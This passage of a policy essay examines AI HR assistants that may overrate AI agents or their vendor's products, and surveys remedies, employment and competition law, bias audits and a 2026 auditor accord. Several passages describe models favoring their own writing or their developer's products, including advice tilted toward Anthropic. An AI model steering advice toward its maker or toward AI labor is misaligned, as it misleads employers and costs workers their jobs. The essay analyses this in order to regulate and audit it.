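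Overruling the software can also make decisions worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. Suppose an assistant makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations. If a reviewer corrects two of them but also overturns five correct recommendations, the employer ends up with 13 errors.

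Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation may matter more than simply having a reviewer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing its recommendation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. An employer could ask managers to choose between the worker and the agent before seeing the assistant's recommendation in a random sample of decisions. Sampling would limit the extra work, and disagreements between managers and the assistant would show where to look for bias.

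### Which remedies reach a trained preference

Removing the profit from steering does not change the model. If an HR company sold its agent business, its assistant would still run on the same model and could still favor machine-written summaries or AI labor. It could also favor products from the model's developer, which is often a different company. The table compares how far each remedy addresses business incentives and preferences learned in training.

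| Remedy | Business incentive | Trained preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using the seller's identity | Stops open favoritism, but leaves the choice of criteria | Reaches it only if the model can't see or infer the identity |
| Required equal treatment of equal options | Reaches it | Reaches it, if someone tests the results |
| Auction for places | Leaves it, since the owner collects the bids | No effect on the model's own ranking |
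| Second offer | Makes steering less profitable | Limits the damage without changing the preference |
| Disclosure | May discourage conflicts or worsen the advice | Helps only if it states a measured bias |
| Structural separation | Removes most of it | No effect |
| Human review | Little, if reviewers follow the advice | Little, for the same reason |

The airline rule banned particular ranking factors, which worked because engineers had written those factors into the software. A language model has no such list, so a rule requiring equal treatment suits it better. An auditor can check for equal treatment by swapping the "human" and "AI" labels and seeing whether the judgment changes, without knowing what causes any bias.

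Hiding names and labels corrects the bias when the model is reacting to them, as it did for the coding agents that stopped favoring certain models' names once they no longer saw them. Hiding names doesn't hide writing style, so an employer would also have to replace written summaries with the same kinds of facts for every candidate. In the résumé experiments, telling the model to ignore authorship reduced self-preference, as did having several models vote, but neither eliminated it.

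Another option is to adjust the scores. If tests show that an assistant rates AI agents 6 points too high on average, the software can subtract 6 points. But the bias may differ between tasks. If the assistant overrates agents by 10 points at forecasting and 2 points at answering customers, subtracting 6 leaves their scores 4 points too high at forecasting and 4 points too low at answering customers. The employer would need a separate correction for each kind of work, and new tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

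A vendor that sells agents has little reason to look for a bias that brings it business, or to fix one quickly. Separation would remove that reluctance, but it wouldn't change the model.

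## Which laws cover AI evaluators, and who audits them

No major employment law in the United States or the EU appears to require a test of whether an AI evaluator favors AI over people or favors its vendor's products. Existing laws cover parts of the problem, depending on who was harmed and how.

Suppose an employer with 500 employees asks its AI HR assistant how to cut costs. The assistant recommends replacing the 100-person customer-support team with AI agents sold by the assistant's vendor, and the employer does so. An audit later finds that the assistant overrated the agents.

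### Competition law

The dismissed employees would have a weak claim under EU competition law, which applies to businesses. The Court of Justice treats employees as part of the business they work for, so they are not legally the vendor's competitors. A freelancer or outsourcing company that lost the support work, or another maker of AI agents, would more plausibly count as a competitor.

US law presents a similar obstacle. Workers can sue employers who agree to hold down wages, because those agreements restrict competition for their labor. But in *Associated General Contractors v. California State Council of Carpenters* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a union's lawsuit partly because the union was neither a consumer nor a competitor in the restricted market. The support team could face the same objection if the vendor had restricted competition between AI agents.

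Human workers could still compete with AI agents in the economic sense. Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether a seller could profit from a small, lasting price increase. In the earlier worked example, the client pays 45 per task for an agent that costs 30 to run. A 5% price increase would raise the vendor's margin from 15 to 17.25, so it would be profitable unless the vendor lost more than this share of its sales:

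2.25 / 17.25 ≈ 13%

If more than 13% of the work would go back to people, human labor limits the price of agents and arguably belongs in the same market. But defining the market that broadly would make the vendor's dominance harder to prove, because its agents would have a much smaller share once all human support work was counted.

US monopolization law requires a company to have monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it, which is similar to the dominance requirement in EU law. Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, which binds only gatekeepers, protects competing services and products, not employees. The strongest competition case would therefore come from a rival agent maker that a dominant HR vendor had shut out.

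### Discrimination law

Discrimination law concerns how an employer treats some people compared with others. Federal law in the United States protects workers from discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, and age if they are 40 or older. Being human is not a protected characteristic, and a court cannot compare a worker's treatment with an AI agent's as it could with another employee's. If an employer replaced everyone on a team for the same reason, a preference for AI would not by itself be unlawful discrimination.

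The effects could still be worse for some groups than others. Suppose 60 of the 100 support workers are aged 40 or older, compared with 120 of the other 400 employees. If the company replaced the team, 60 of its 180 older employees would lose their jobs (33%), compared with 40 of its 320 younger ones (12.5%). Older employees would be 2.7 times as likely to lose their jobs, even though the assistant did not use age as a factor.

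In the United States, a practice that disproportionately harms older workers is lawful if the employer relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Cost and quality can qualify, so the workers would need to show more than the unequal effect to win. The audit would help them if it showed that the employer knew the assistant overrated agents and followed its advice anyway. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination by age or disability, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way for the employer to achieve a legitimate aim.

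The measures an AI evaluator uses could put disabled workers at a disadvantage. An assistant that compares messages answered per hour might underrate a worker who uses a screen reader, even if a small change to her software would let her work faster. US law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, and an employer that dismissed her because of the comparison might not have done so. A preference for machine-written text could also disadvantage people whose writing shows that English is not their first language. If the effect were large enough, it would support a claim of national-origin discrimination.

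Workers may have to bring such cases themselves. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing the law against practices with unequal effects contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. A memo can reduce the number of cases the government brings, though it cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

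Mills also describes *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over whether an AI vendor can be liable for discrimination. In May 2025, a federal court let applicants aged 40 and over jointly pursue an age discrimination claim against Workday, which denies the allegations. If the applicants win, vendors will have more reason to test how their tools treat different groups of people, but the case would not give anyone a right to be compared fairly with an AI agent.

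### Deception and undisclosed interests

The employer could have a claim if the vendor misled it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, so deception law is better suited than most laws to a bias that training produced without anyone planning it.

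In 2020, LendEDU, a website that ranked student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle with the FTC. The FTC alleged that the site called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to lenders. An HR vendor would run a similar risk if it advertised objective staffing advice and secretly took commissions from companies that make AI agents.

The vendor in the example has a better defense because it sells the agent under its own name. A manager who knows this may expect some favoritism. The claim against the vendor would be stronger if it had promised neutral advice, hidden the agent's failures, or recommended another company's agent without disclosing a commission. A vendor that had never tested its assistant would also struggle to show a reasonable basis for calling the advice objective.

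The employer's position is weaker if there was no misleading statement. A professional adviser with a duty of loyalty usually has to disclose a conflict of interest, but a seller dealing with another business generally does not have to volunteer its own. The contract may also require the employer to check the assistant's advice. An employer could write a disclosure duty into the contract.

The support workers would have difficulty using any of these rules, because the vendor made its claims to their employer. The workers lost their jobs because of the advice but did not rely on it. In the EU, the main law on unfair commercial practices protects consumers, so even the employer would have to use contract law or the narrower rules on misleading advertising to businesses.

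### Employment rules for AI

Several places have written rules specifically for AI in employment. The table shows what testing for bias each one requires.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Required test |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly outside audit by sex, race and ethnicity |
| California civil-rights rules | In force since October 2025 | None, but testing can support a defense |
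| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | In force since January 2026 | None |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Apply from January 1, 2027 | No bias audit, but a risk assessment |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Applies from January 1, 2027 | None |
| EU AI Act, employment systems | Main duties apply from December 2, 2027 | Vendor checks its data for possible discrimination |

The rules in the table mainly cover how software treats some people compared with others. None requires the label swaps or control models that would reveal a preference for AI labor or for a vendor's agent.

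### New York City's audit requirement

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. It was the first US law of its kind, according to the city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). An independent auditor must test the software no more than a year before an employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

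The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The law sets no minimum ratio, so it relies on publicity and other discrimination laws to make employers act. It also does not cover layoffs, so it would not apply to the recommendation to replace the support team.

Even in hiring, the audit would miss a preference for AI that affected all groups equally. Suppose an assistant reviews 500 men and 500 women for support jobs, recommends 10% of each, and gives the rest of the work to AI agents. The impact ratio is 1.0 for both groups, a perfect result. The ratio would be the same if the assistant had recommended 1% or 50% of each group.

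The audit could detect self-preference bias indirectly if some groups used the evaluator's model more than others. Suppose 40% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants use it, and the evaluator shortlists 30% of applicants who use it and 10% of those who don't. It then shortlists 18% of the men and 14% of the women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.78. The published figures would show this gap but not its cause, the evaluator's preference for writing produced with its own model.

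### Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that processes personal data and materially influences employment decisions. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the state's attorney general adopted the final rules on November 19, 2026. If an employer looks at a score or recommendation about a person before deciding, the rules presume that it influenced the decision, but the employer can present evidence that it didn't.

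Whether the law covers the advice about the support team depends on how the assistant produced it. If the assistant compared each worker's record with the agent's and listed people to dismiss, the law would probably apply. If it compared only the team's total cost with the price of the agents, it may not have produced anything about an individual. The vendor could also cite an exclusion for "differentiated product recommendations". The attorney general could reply that this exclusion was not meant for dismissals, since the same clause lists advertising, marketing and search.

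The law also excludes general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for employment decisions, if their usage policy prohibits that use. It excludes low-stakes workflow management too, unless it materially affects a person's pay or access to work. An assistant that gradually gave support workers fewer tasks might therefore fall outside the law until the change affected their pay or jobs.

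Where the law applies, the employer must notify people that it uses such software. If the employer decides against someone, it must explain within 30 days what role the software played and how to ask for more information, including the developer's name. The worker can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply adopt the software's answer. A support worker could therefore learn who made the assistant, but the law does not require anyone to tell her that the same company sold the agents.

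Developers must tell employers about their software's known limitations and risks. A vendor that ran a label swap and found a preference for AI might have to disclose it. With no duty to test, vendors therefore have some reason not to look for one. The law's record-keeping requirement is more useful to auditors. Developers and employers must keep relevant records for at least three years, and developers' records must include version identifiers and change logs.

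Colorado's earlier AI law, which never took effect, would have required risk-management programs, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. The new law drops all three, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Those duties concerned discrimination between people, so they probably would not have required a test for favoring AI either. But a company that had to assess its software every year could have added such a test at little extra cost.

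Only the attorney general can enforce the new law's own requirements, and generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for 2026–27, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. An unintended bias in a language model would be a low priority under that plan.

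### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. This covers recruitment, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and employers must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The rule would apply if the assistant's recommendation disproportionately harmed older workers, but Illinois does not require the employer to check for such harm in advance.

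California's civil-rights rules apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the test was, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test how a system treats protected groups, but much less reason to compare how it treats people and AI agents.

California's privacy rules apply only to software that replaces human judgment. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a decision falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a manager at the employer met these conditions before replacing the team, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's law still could. The experiments on human review suggest that such a manager might still follow a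 biased recommendation.

Where California's privacy rules apply, workers get notice, information about how the system processed their data, and either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include one for some hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. California also exempts smaller companies that neither handle large amounts of personal data nor earn most of their revenue from selling it, but Colorado does not.

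Connecticut law comes closer to addressing the replacement of people with AI. Since October 1, 2026, employers there that file the notices required before large layoffs have had to disclose whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). These notices could show how often employers replace workers with AI, but not whether the AI was better or whether its seller had recommended it.

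### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies many employment systems as high-risk, including software for hiring, promoting and dismissing people, evaluating their performance, and assigning tasks based on their behavior or personal traits. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as machinery start on August 2, 2028, so that date matters less for HR software.

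Once the duties apply, vendors will have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent people to that oversight and inform workers and their representatives before using the system. The oversight rules explicitly cover people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

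The EU AI Act might be read to cover a preference for AI labor. EU law recognizes protection from unjustified dismissal as a fundamental right, so a vendor may have to consider the risk that people will lose their jobs because its agent was overrated. The act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and an assistant that consistently overrates agents is inaccurate. But no regulator or court appears to have adopted either argument, and the act doesn't specify a test that would settle the question.

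Vendors of most employment systems check their own compliance, so no outside auditor has to examine a system before it goes on sale. An HR vendor that also sells AI agents would decide for itself whether the risk of its system favoring those agents needs testing.

### How the New York audits have worked

New York's law gives the best evidence of what happens when a government requires outside audits of hiring software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

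The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software because a person made the final choice. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to publish that judgment, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. An employer whose audit shows poor results also has a reason to conclude that it didn't need one.

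*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found weak enforcement by the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, partly because people rarely know that software rejected them. Most of the auditors' test calls about the law to the city's helpline did not reach the right office.

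The agency has since changed its general approach to enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously worked at the FTC, and notes increases in funding and staff. This may lead to more hiring cases, but the agency also enforces many other consumer and workplace laws.

Better enforcement would not fix the limits of the audit itself. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on or studied these audits. They found that auditors disagreed about what the law required and had trouble getting the data they needed, which employers and vendors often held separately. An audit for vendor bias would need even more access, including to system prompts and commercial terms.

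### The Gujarat experiment

Local Law 144 defines an independent auditor as someone who did not help develop, distribute or use the software and has no financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the company can choose the auditor and pay for the audit. An auditor who reports problems, or just uses a stricter method than competitors, may lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat already required certain factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years, and one group continued to choose and pay its own auditors.

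In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also reduced pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the most polluting factories reduced it the most.

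The auditors in both groups were outside companies, so formal separation from the factory was not enough to make them report truthfully. The experiment changed several incentives at once, so it does not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. A government that adopted only payment from a central fund might get a smaller benefit.

A regulator could adapt the whole Gujarat arrangement to AI evaluators. Vendors would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign auditors at random, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests would be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions can change within hours, while an auditor can send the same files to a saved version of a model. The vendor would have to preserve that version, and the regulator would have to make sure customers were using the same one.

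Making audits more truthful would achieve less without a standard to enforce. Factories in Gujarat had legal pollution limits, and the regulator could punish or close those that exceeded them. No comparable limit exists for how much an HR assistant may favor AI agents. An honest auditor could report that an assistant favors them by 8 percentage points, but the vendor might have no legal duty to reduce that preference.

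### The auditors promised for December 31, 2026

In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the auditors' reports.

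The outside auditor will assess whether the company's controls work. Those controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The controls should also prevent models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying the auditors will "monitor model safety". Neither account mentions commercial bias, hiring or the treatment of workers.

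An auditor could argue that a model that secretly promotes its maker's products is badly aligned, and could reasonably start with the experiments in which Claude models gave more favorable advice about Anthropic. But the White House refers to alignment "around critical areas", and the risks it names are about security, so a company that didn't want its model's product recommendations audited could say they were outside the agreement.

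Even a broad audit of these companies' models would miss much of the problem. Workday and Upwork did not sign, and an HR vendor can add its own instructions to a model that has passed an audit.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies are due to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold their board reviews by then. Each company hires its own auditor, so the accord keeps the main conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

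Government examiners can also face pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal center for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a government assigned the auditors, it would also need to protect them from political interference, or they might hesitate to report problems at a company the government favored.
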